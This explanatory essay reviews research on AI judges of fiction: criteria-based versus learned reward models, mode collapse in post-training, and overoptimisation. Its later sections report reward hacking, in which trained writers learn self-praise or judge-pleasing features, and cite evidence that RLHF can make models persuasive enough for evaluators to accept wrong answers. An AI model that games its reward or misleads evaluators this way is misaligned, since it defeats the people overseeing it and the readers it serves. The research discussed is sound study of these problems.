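The study found no gap for the Wigleaf Top 50, a curated list of very short fiction. The criteria model scored 0.605 and the full model 0.593. One might expect experts' choices to show the largest gap if literary taste were hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues suggest that curators have to defend their choices and so favour qualities they can state. But every model scored between 0.56 and 0.61 on this task, with only 1,568 stories to learn from. None learned much of the curators' taste, so the result can't show whether the curators could have put it into words.

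Surprisingly, written criteria captured about 85% of what the full model could predict about upvotes on jokes. The two strongest were "misdirection/reveal", which a comedy teacher might recognise, and "virality/shareability", which nearly restates the outcome. A language model can apply the second only because it has already learned something about what people share. In this study, then, a preference is articulable if a short phrase is enough for Gemma to recognise it, even if the same phrase might be useless to someone who had never heard a joke.

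Mathematics and software have gaps too, of up to 26% and 28%. Although a computer can check the work in these fields, the labels record which answers people accepted or upvoted and which code changes maintainers merged. On a mathematics forum, checks for correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker accepted (AUC of 0.55 at most). Presumably most of the answers were right, and askers accepted the one that helped them.

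Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgment (a rank correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective knowledge, which large groups hold without stating it. The correlation is weak support for that connection because it accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks and, as they acknowledge, mostly reflects larger gaps for crowd votes than for experts' picks. Crowd votes may also depend more on luck and timing than a jury's decision does.

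Pooling groups with different standards can also create a gap that looks like tacit knowledge, even when each group's standards are clear. One task was to predict which posts the moderators of four Reddit forums for longer writing would remove. On the pooled forums, the criteria model scored 0.606 and the full model 0.889. Spangher and colleagues then fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, and the scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. The forums enforced different norms, and a full model can often identify the forum from the post. Fitting the upvoted stories separately by genre didn't reduce their gap, so differences between genres don't seem to explain it.

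### What happens when criteria do the choosing

A developer usually wants a judge to pick the best of several texts, so Spangher and colleagues also measured *selection regret*. For each of 523 story prompts, both models picked the story they scored highest. The full model picked a popular story 72.8% of the time and the criteria model 66.7%. The difference, 6.1 percentage points, is the regret from using criteria. A random pick would have been popular 54.2% of the time. The two models chose different stories for 46% of the prompts. Only the full model's pick was popular for 101 prompts, and only the criteria model's was for 69.

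Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, but this count overstates the evidence. Three of the 13 were tasks on academic papers with no groups to choose from, where regret just repeats the difference in AUC. Of the other ten, only three were clearly above zero.

Those tests used texts written by people. To see what might happen in training, Spangher and colleagues had three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Phi-4) write stories in several styles for each prompt, and added the human-written stories to the set. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top-ranked story was a scene between master and apprentice, half of it dialogue, with top marks for escalation and payoff. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth out of 22.

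They report an asymmetry in these rankings. In the main text, the full model's favourite lands at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's favourite reaches only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. They compare this to *Goodhart's law*, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, and conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses unstated preferences. But the appendix gives the 71st and 69th percentiles, averaged over stories, jokes and mathematics answers. A two-point gap is much weaker evidence than a ten-point gap, and they concede that the judge's coarse scale for scoring each criterion could have produced the asymmetry.

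Another result from this experiment favors the criteria model. In the larger set of prompts, where people wrote a quarter of the stories, the criteria model chose a human story 74% of the time and the full model 55%. The full model was trained only on human stories, so it had no chance to learn the flaws of chatbot stories. A developer who wanted to avoid machine-sounding prose might have done better with the criteria model. No human readers compared the two models' picks, and Spangher and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so the study doesn't show how a writing model would change if trained with either one.

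### When a model explains its own taste

Another way to get criteria is to ask a capable model to explain its judgments. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested whether such explanations match the scores. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, sorted 30 texts into six levels, from Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf down to anonymous forum posts, and got about 79% right. Its reasoning gave more weight to deliberate craft, depth and a distinctive voice than to correctness alone, and often cited precise vocabulary as a strength.

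Moëll then damaged five famous passages in different ways and had the model score them again out of ten. In one version, Morrison's "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom" became "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger". Simplifying vocabulary like this lowered the score by only 0.41 points on average. Removing imagery lowered it by 0.56, flattening the rhythm by 1.99, making the voice generic by 2.34 and breaking up the sentence structure by 2.78. A second model, QwQ-32B, was also least sensitive to vocabulary.

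So vocabulary mattered more in the model's explanations than in its scores. How much more is unclear, because swapping a few words leaves most of a passage intact, while breaking up its sentences changes nearly all of it. DeepSeek R1 also named the author or the book for most of the literary texts, so it may have still scored Morrison's writing as hers after it was edited. Moëll didn't compare the model with human readers, who might have reacted the same way.

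The losses also varied greatly by author. Woolf lost 5.7 points when her voice was made generic, while George Orwell lost 0.4. A rubric that gives voice the same weight in every story would misjudge one of them, unless the edit changed Orwell's plain prose less. When building a rubric, it is safer to test each criterion against actual choices, as Spangher and colleagues did, than to trust a model's account of its own standards.

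### Does the gap show that taste can't be put into words?

Spangher and colleagues state that they haven't shown the gap left by the criteria to be tacit knowledge that can't be put into words, only that several other explanations fail to account for it.

Failed attempts to close the gap between the written criteria and the full model are the best evidence that what the criteria miss is hard to put into words. Language models and human annotators read stories that the full model had judged correctly and the criteria had not, and described what the criteria had missed. Adding nine of these descriptions as new criteria left the gap for stories unchanged. In another attempt, a language model named twelve features inside the full model that seemed to carry the missing information. For eleven of them, scores based on the names were almost unrelated to the features themselves, though this may only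 show that the names were bad.

One experiment suggests that words can carry most of what is missing. Gemma wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many votes it had received, and a new model learned to predict votes from the descriptions alone. It reached 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories and 0.665 for the criteria. The descriptions therefore recovered

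(0.771 − 0.665) / (0.802 − 0.665) ≈ 77%

of the advantage. Gemma's praise doesn't explain this, because in a smaller test, flat plot summaries without any evaluative language did almost as well. One difference was in the events: 41% of the descriptions of upvoted stories mentioned a comic twist or subversion, compared with 31% of the others.

A short description can put into words much of what Reddit users respond to in a particular story. But nobody has written down the rule for which descriptions go with success, and the model had to learn it from tens of thousands of examples. The rule may be a very long list of small tendencies, each of which could be described. It would then be tacit only because there is too much to write down.

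Some criteria are easy to state but hard to apply to one text at a time. Given a criterion like "avoid overused jokes", the judge marked 99% of the jokes as cheap or overused. It had no record of what the forum's regular readers had already seen, whereas the full model had trained on that forum and could have learned which jokes were stale. Letting the judge search earlier posts might supply some of that experience. For academic citations, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria model information about how similar papers had fared, and this closed 46% of the gap. The same method closed only 12% of the gap for stories, although it matched texts crudely, by their shared words.

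Norms that change are harder to write down. When Spangher and colleagues trained the full model only on jokes up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from the next two years, its lead over the criteria fell from 0.060 to 0.007. Nearly all of that lead had depended on recent examples, as one would expect if it came from Collins's collective knowledge or from passing memes. The lead held up much better for accepted papers and popular news articles. They didn't run this test for stories.

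Even a complete rubric would need a reader who understands it as its writer did. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review of the inspections reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. Literary criteria such as "earned ending" require far more interpretation than a food-safety code.

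The most obvious missing test is of a rubric written by people who know the forum well, a gap that Spangher and colleagues list among their limitations. Long-standing members of r/WritingPrompts could write criteria, see where they fail and revise them, using a judge given several years of the forum's stories. If a model trained on votes still did much better, and timing didn't explain its lead, that would considerably strengthen the case that readers share a taste they can't state. Until someone tries this, developers building a model to judge fiction have good reason to train it on examples as well as criteria, but no good reason to assume that written criteria can't do better.

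## How training on preferences narrows the writing

Developers train a writing model to score well with the judge, and the model usually writes less varied text afterward than it did before. When a model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers, this is called *mode collapse*. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for three separate stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

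Any one of these stories might please a reader. But a reward model scores each story on its own, so the hundredth story with a character named Elara scores as well as the first.

### How a liking for the familiar compounds

Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to take in. Zhang and colleagues argue that this affects preference labels too. They call the effect *typicality bias*: when two texts are equally good, raters tend to choose the more familiar one. They write the learned reward as

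reward(text) = quality(text) + α × log π_ref(text)

Here π_ref(text) is the probability that the starting model assigns to the text, used as a proxy for how familiar the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

Under the standard training objective, a text's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the drift penalty that the first section called τ. Putting in the biased reward gives

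new probability ∝ π_ref(text) × e^(α log π_ref(text)/β) × e^(quality/β)

= π_ref(text)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

A familiar text therefore has two advantages, since the starting model was already likely to write it and the reward model then scores it higher.

Suppose a story has three equally good openings, which the starting model uses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and that α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing each by their sum, 0.244, gives new probabilities of about 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%. The least common opening drops from one story in 10 to one in 244, even though it is as good as the other two. Halving β, the drift penalty, raises the exponent to 5, and the model then uses the most common opening about 97% of the time.

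Without the bias, the split would have stayed at 60, 30 and 10. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would also reproduce their bias.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more predictable answer also got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured predictability as an answer's probability under a base model, which has had no post-training. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

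They also checked four other preference datasets, in which the preferred answer was the more predictable one about 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because they couldn't match those answers on correctness, and because GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

Even the HelpSteer estimate may partly reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often more predictable. The answers also weren't fiction, where readers may value surprise more.

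A bigger problem is that the estimate and the derivation measure predictability differently. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token (a word or part of a word). For texts of T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, so the exponent becomes

1 + α/(βT)

With a measured typicality bias of α = 0.57, a drift penalty of β = 0.1 and a story of 300 tokens, the exponent is only 1.02, which would hardly narrow the writing. Reaching an exponent of 3 would take a drift penalty of about 0.001. The effect could be stronger in practice, because some developers drop the penalty altogether and a reward model may respond more strongly to a few stock phrases than an average over the whole answer suggests. Typicality bias is probably real, but the measured α doesn't show that it is strong enough to make stories collapse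 into a few similar ones.

### Getting some of the variety back

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five stories and the probability of each, instead of asking for one story. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, and the most typical answer to a request for several stories is a varied set. When asked for US states one at a time, a model mostly names a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with their probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

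Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of a set of poems as one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs. For Tulu 3 70B, an openly documented model, variety was 45.4% before post-training and 10.8% after preference training with an ordinary prompt. The new prompt raised it to about 30%, recovering a little over half of what post-training had removed. In the other models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new prompt made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

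People also rated the outputs as more varied with the new prompt, though the difference was smaller. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their ratings rose from 2.74 with ordinary prompts to 3.06 with the new one for pairs of stories, and from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems. For jokes the rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01, but just asking for five jokes raised it to 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that, for questions with many right answers, asking for probabilities did about as well as just asking for many answers, or slightly worse.

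The remedy also works on newer models, at least for characters' names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, write 44,782 stories in four languages. On average, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. That figure fell by 89% when the models first wrote each story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names, with a probability for each.

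Forbidding each model's 20 favourite names worked less well. Those names nearly disappeared, but new favourites replaced them, such as Hemlock in stories by Gemma. Characters still shared a name about 1.6% of the time. The ban also led models to use more invented names. In English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in official name records fell from 52% to 20%. Turning on reasoning didn't reduce the repetition.

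Prompts can bring back the other stories and names, so much of the range evidently survives post-training, but the trained model rarely uses it by default.

### Where the variety goes

Some developers publish their models after each stage of post-training, which lets researchers see when the variety disappears. The table combines three studies and gives the share of the base model's variety that remained after supervised fine-tuning (training the model to imitate example answers), after preference training with DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which mostly used rewards a program can check.

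| Model and measure | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, meaning of poems | 46% | 24% | |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 32B, style of story continuations | 83% | about 40% | about 40% |

The two middle rows come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They studied Olmo 3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data as well as the models. For each prompt, they generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

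The Think version was trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost 62% of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and was then trained on answers from a broader set of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference training then reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, which had little left.

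The trade-off is clearest in the stories. On prompts from r/WritingPrompts, the base model's 16 attempts amounted to about 6.9 effectively different stories, compared with about 2.6 for both finished versions. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished Think model's stories also used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, even though its 16 attempts told much the same story.

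Some narrowing is just the removal of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on six tasks where a program can identify right answers. On one coding test, variety among correct answers made up less than 10% of the variety lost. On a test of following precise instructions, it made up 83%. Nobody can make the same calculation for fiction, because no program can identify which stories were mistakes.

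The last row of the table comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*. They cut off human stories at four points, had each checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model write five continuations, and compared these with what the human author had written next. The stories came from the New Yorker (3,023), a set of writing workshops (230) and the self-publishing site StoryStar (100). For the New Yorker stories they found:

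| Measure | Human | Base | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style across stories | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from human style | | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first row shows how much the jumps in topic from sentence to sentence vary in size (their standard deviation divided by their average). A story that lingers on one subject and then changes abruptly scores higher than one that moves in even steps. The finished model's jumps were about as large as a human author's, but more regular.

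The second row suggests that preference training narrows style considerably. The base model's style varied about six times as much as the human authors' did. Imitation reduced this variation to roughly the human level, and preference training then reduced it to about half that level. The table of three studies shows the same pattern for repeated continuations of one story, where imitation removed 17% of the variety in style and preference training removed about half of the rest. The effect of imitation is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues also changed the prompt at that step, from raw text to a chat instruction.

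A classifier labelled the emotion in each sentence. Conflict made up about 20% of the human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the finished model's. Neutral sentences made up 29%, 13% and 45%, respectively. Li and colleagues say the finished model was further from the human authors than the base model was, but their figures contradict this. The base model was 27 points too high on conflict and the finished model about 12 points too low, and both were off by 16 points on neutral sentences. In three other model families, post-training also brought emotional charge closer to the New Yorker level. Post-training flattened the emotion, but the base model had been too melodramatic to begin with.

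The study also found that the finished model continued different kinds of stories in similar ways. New Yorker authors wrote much more conflict, surprise and curiosity than the other two groups, a spread of 17.8 percentage points. When the model continued the same stories, the spread was 3.3 points, and differences in style between the three sources almost vanished. No readers judged the continuations, so the study doesn't show whether people would find them dull.

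### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace one recurring story back to its source. They sent five versions of the request "write a story" to four models from different developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo), and each model answered each version 1,000 times. Just over half of the 20,000 stories had a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, mostly names and old-fashioned professions.

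These words are rare in human fiction. "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. It is nearly as rare in web text as in the novels, and somewhat more common in the stories used for OLMo's post-training, at 53 per million. Just under 4% of those stories (3,053 of 78,958) contain one of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in the imitation data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

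Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training stories can't explain the pattern alone. They speculate that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in those stories, leaving harmless characters such as the lighthouse keeper.

Typicality bias offers another explanation, because it can make an uncommon story dominant if that story starts out more common than any other single story. Suppose that before preference training, 4% of a model's stories are the lighthouse story and the other 96% are divided evenly among 960 kinds, at 0.1% each. If all the stories are equally good, an exponent of 2 raises the lighthouse story's share to 62.5%, and an exponent of 3 raises it to 98.5%. These starting figures are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by generating stories with OLMo's public checkpoints from each stage of training.

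Hamilton and Mimno counted the 11 words only in the chosen texts, but preference training learns from the difference between chosen and rejected texts. If the rejected stories have just as many lighthouses, the preference labels gave the model no direct reason to write more of them. No one has retrained the model without the 3,053 stories either, which would be the most convincing test of whether those stories matter.

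### Labels, imitation or optimisation

Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias a fundamental cause of mode collapse, but their results for Tulu show that it can't be the only one. Variety roughly halved during imitation, from 45.4% to 20.8%, before the model had learned from any preference pairs. It roughly halved again, to 10.8%, during preference training. Even this second drop doesn't have to come from human taste, because preference labels can come from other models. Some of the labels for Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, came from a GPT model.

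Imitation data seems to matter mainly for its variety. A model that copies two teachers should end up about as narrow as they are, and Instruct's partial recovery on broader data fits this. But the data's variety can't be the whole explanation, since Think and Instruct were trained on different data and still kept similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the data affected when and how sharply variety fell more than how much remained at the end.

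Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give good reason to think that imitation doesn't inherently narrow writing. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. For the three story openings, this chance is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 before training and about 0.80 after training with an exponent of 3.

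They then compare a model's matching probability with that of the people it imitates. Averaged over many training runs, with p for the people's probabilities and b for the model's average error in each,

model's matching probability = people's matching probability + variance between runs + sum of b² + 2 × sum of (p × b)

The variance and the squared errors can only make the model too repetitive. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the most common answers, and the model can then be too varied. For instance, a model that used the three openings 40%, 30% and 30% of the time would repeat itself in 34% of pairs, compared with 46% for the people it was meant to imitate.

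In their experiments, small models trained from scratch on an artificial language were too varied when they had very little data and too repetitive when they had more. Among chat models writing computer programs, two from the Qwen family were more varied than human programmers and two from the Gemma family were less varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to the human level of variety.

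Survey answers gave a similar result. At first, three of the same four models were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as real respondents to give matching answers. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on three large surveys. With fewer examples, though, one model that had started close to the human level became more than twice as repetitive as people. So training on a small number of human answers can narrow a model even when the answers are varied, and training on more can undo this. The experiments included no fiction and no preference training, and the largest model had only about 4 billion parameters.

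Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. So a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are. Preference training doesn't guarantee this, because it optimizes for high scores rather than for matching the range of things people write.

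*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from the optimisation itself, which maximises average reward, and that the drift penalty only counteracts it. Without a penalty, a model gets the highest average reward by always writing the top-scoring story, even if the next one scores almost as well. With a weak penalty, it still writes a story with a modestly higher score far more often, as with the two poems in the first section, even without any typicality bias.

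However, optimisation doesn't narrow every kind of text. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, code and following instructions. These versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of it on stories. But their training hadn't rewarded good stories, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Training on code rewards did reduce variety in code. This suggests that optimisation narrows the kind of text it rewards, so training against a reward model for fiction would probably narrow fiction.

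The way developers sample text from a finished model also affects how varied the writing is. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that common sampling methods, which suit questions with correct answers, lead models to return mostly conventional results. Sampling can't explain the differences between checkpoints in the Olmo studies, since each study used the same sampling settings throughout.

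The evidence best supports a combined account in which imitating a few sources removes much of the variety, and preference training often removes about half of what remains. It is still unknown how much of that second loss comes from raters' liking for the familiar, rather than from optimising any score hard. One way to find out would be to train two copies of a model on the same texts, one with ordinary labels and one with labels corrected for predictability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also provides some evidence that a model's writing can narrow without a matching change in its judgment. It reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

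### Repeating itself and resembling others

When a model's answers to the same prompt become less varied, different users who enter that prompt also get more similar stories. The model produces each answer independently, whether the requests come from one user or two. This narrowing doesn't by itself make a sea story resemble a war story, or make one company's model write like another's.

For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write 1,130,888 poems using combinations of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Two poems by the same model in the same form and on the same subject shared more vocabulary than poems by models picked at random.

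Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, whatever the subject. Other habits were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models began 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models could rhyme many more words than they usually did. Each rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more of the common ones. Comparing samples of 1,442 poems from each model would be fairer. Matthews and Hamilton also didn't test any base models, so their results can't show that post-training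 caused the repetition.

Different models also overlap in much simpler tasks. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports that on a test of naming unrelated words, 19 words were among the 30 favourites of at least three of six models, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were favourites in all three model families tested. These overlaps are real, though researchers dispute the broader claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models write much the same thing.

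A reward model's taste could easily make stories written for the same prompt more alike, as the three openings show. It could also make stories from different prompts more alike, if the reward model gives a small bonus to some feature whatever the request. At a drift penalty of 0.1, a bonus of half a point for including a lighthouse would raise the share of stories with one from 1% to 60%, whether the prompt asked for a sea story or a war story.

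Preference training could make different companies' models more alike or less alike, depending on whose sense of the familiar the labels reflect. Suppose one model uses three openings 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and another uses them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. A story from one model then shares its opening with a story from the other 37% of the time. If training sharpens each model towards its own favourite, by cubing its probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, this falls to 20%. But raters don't know which openings a particular model favours. If the same raters label for both companies, and find the openings familiar in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, both models move towards the first opening, and their stories share an opening 62% of the time.

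Shared taste among raters could therefore make models converge, but so could other things developers share. Many developers train on similar web text, and some train on outputs from other companies' models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on answers from QwQ, DeepSeek and GPT models. Training on a popular model's stories could spread its lighthouse keepers to other models even if no reward model favoured them. Researchers could test whether reward models favour lighthouses by taking a few hundred stories set in one, moving each to a railway station or a bakery with as few other changes as possible, and checking whether reward models from different developers score the lighthouse version higher.

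## How writers learn to please the judge instead of the reader

A model that keeps returning to lighthouses might still write lighthouse stories that people enjoy, but training against a score can also make the individual stories worse. Raising the score improves the writing at first, but later the score keeps rising while readers like the results less. This is called *overoptimisation*, and it happens when training leads the writer to texts that the judge scores too highly.

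### How a rare mistake takes over

A hypothetical model writes ordinary stories about 90% of the time and good ones 10% of the time. A reward model correctly scores the ordinary stories 6 and the good ones 8. But one story in 10,000 is a kind of gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores 10. A developer who checks the reward model on 1,000 of these stories has a 90% chance of seeing no gibberish. The table shows what the standard training objective does as the developer weakens the drift penalty τ.

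| Drift penalty | Average score | Good stories | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2 | 10% | 0.01% |
| τ = 1 | 6.9 | 45% | 0.3% |
| τ = 0.5 | 7.8 | 82% | 4.5% |
| τ = 0.2 | 9.9 | 4% | 96% |

Moderate training helps a great deal here, but stronger training ruins the model. Someone judging only by the average score would still pick the last row.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as

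score = true quality + bias + noise

and defines *reward hacking* as training that raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. A writer can't learn to exploit noise that changes with every reading, but it can learn any feature that reliably earns undeserved points.

Self-praise is one such feature. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained against a scalar reward model wrote answers about 50% longer than those of a model trained by imitation. Needless explanation and praise of its own work made up 22% of its text, compared with 10% for the imitation model. The figure was about 4% for a version trained against a generative reward model, but that version also used a different training algorithm, so the change of reward model may not explain the whole difference. Few human authors end a story by explaining how good it is, so preference pairs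 written by people would presumably contain little evidence against the habit.

Overoptimisation can happen even if nobody retrains the writer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes research in which one model repeatedly revised its output while another evaluated it, and the evaluations grew more favourable as the quality fell. The survey also cites evidence that RLHF can make models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accept wrong answers more often.

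### When a score leaves something out

The reward model in the gibberish example makes a mistake, but a score can also do harm by omitting something people value, even when everything it rewards is good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) for a simple model in which a person always wants more of each of several attributes, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A machine receives a score that depends on only some of these attributes, and keeps raising that score.

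Suppose a 1,000-word story consists of v words of description and p words of plot. Its value to the reader is √v + √p, so each extra word of either kind adds less than the one before. Its score is √v, so plot adds nothing to it.

| Description | Plot | Score | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 800 words | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| 500 words | 500 words | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| 800 words | 200 words | 28.3 | 42.4 |
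| 1,000 words | 0 words | 31.6 | 31.6 |

If the story has 200 words of description, adding more improves it at first. At 800 words, it is only as good for the reader as it was at 200, and a story that is all description is a quarter less valuable than the original.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the score ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the score includes. In their example, the operators of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the score includes, the total value of all four eventually falls below where it started.

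Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster, so they also give two conditions that together guarantee a loss. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as it increases, provided the attributes contribute separately to value and resource use and each further unit always requires at least some fixed amount of resources. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. Under both conditions, any fixed score based on only some of the attributes eventually leaves people worse off, whatever algorithm the machine uses. People's welfare can fall without limit if the omitted attribute can.

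The second condition can easily fail for stories. If the reader cared three times as much about description, the value would be 3√v + √p. Increasing the description from 200 words to 1,000 would then raise the value from 70.7 to 94.9. That is slightly below the maximum of 100, but much better than leaving the story alone.

The argument fits rubrics best, because a rubric lists some qualities and omits others. Spangher and colleagues were looking for a mild form of this loss when they used written criteria to choose stories. A reward model trained on whole texts is more likely to underweight a quality than to ignore it. A quality also need not suffer if it takes nothing away from the others. A well-chosen character name, for example, takes no words from the plot. The theorem also assumes that the machine keeps optimizing, whereas a drift penalty stops it early. In the example, a developer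 would get the best story by stopping at 500 words, but finding that point requires the last column of the table, which only readers can supply.

A score that includes everything people want can still be unsafe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a score that rewards the real goal heavily but also gives a small reward to a step on the way. In its main example, a machine that reaches the goal must then spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more reward on average by staying at the step before. Similarly, a judge of fiction that gave a small reward for suspense in itself could teach a writer to keep adding mysteries and never solve them.

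Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repeatedly updating the score so that it rewards whatever people currently value most for the resources it uses. When a story has 200 words of description, another word of description is worth twice as much as another word of plot, so the score should reward description. At 500 words, another word of either is worth the same, and the machine should stop. They prove that this updating brings steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. To train a writer this way, people have to keep reading its stories and correcting the score.

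### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for texts that OpenAI's models badly overrate. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then altered them step by step, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of ten.

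The models consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings. One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" and still scored highly. Heilig tested models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, and found the effect with reasoning turned on as well. Nonsense also sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the models' ratings of arguments. The Star gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

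After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT had started calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects someone at OpenAI taught the model to recognise them. If so, retesting with the same phrases would make the fault look smaller than it is.

Heilig has also suggested that GPT-5's own fiction is overwrought because OpenAI optimised the model to write prose that other language models rate highly. His ratings support part of this explanation, because they show that these models overrate pseudo-literary nonsense, a weakness that such training could exploit. But they don't show how OpenAI trained GPT-5 or which judges it used. The high ratings could also have a simpler cause. Rare words, myth and broken syntax are common in admired modernist prose, and a model that has learned this association may apply it to text that means nothing. GPT-5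 could have learned to write that way from the same prose, without any judge rewarding it.

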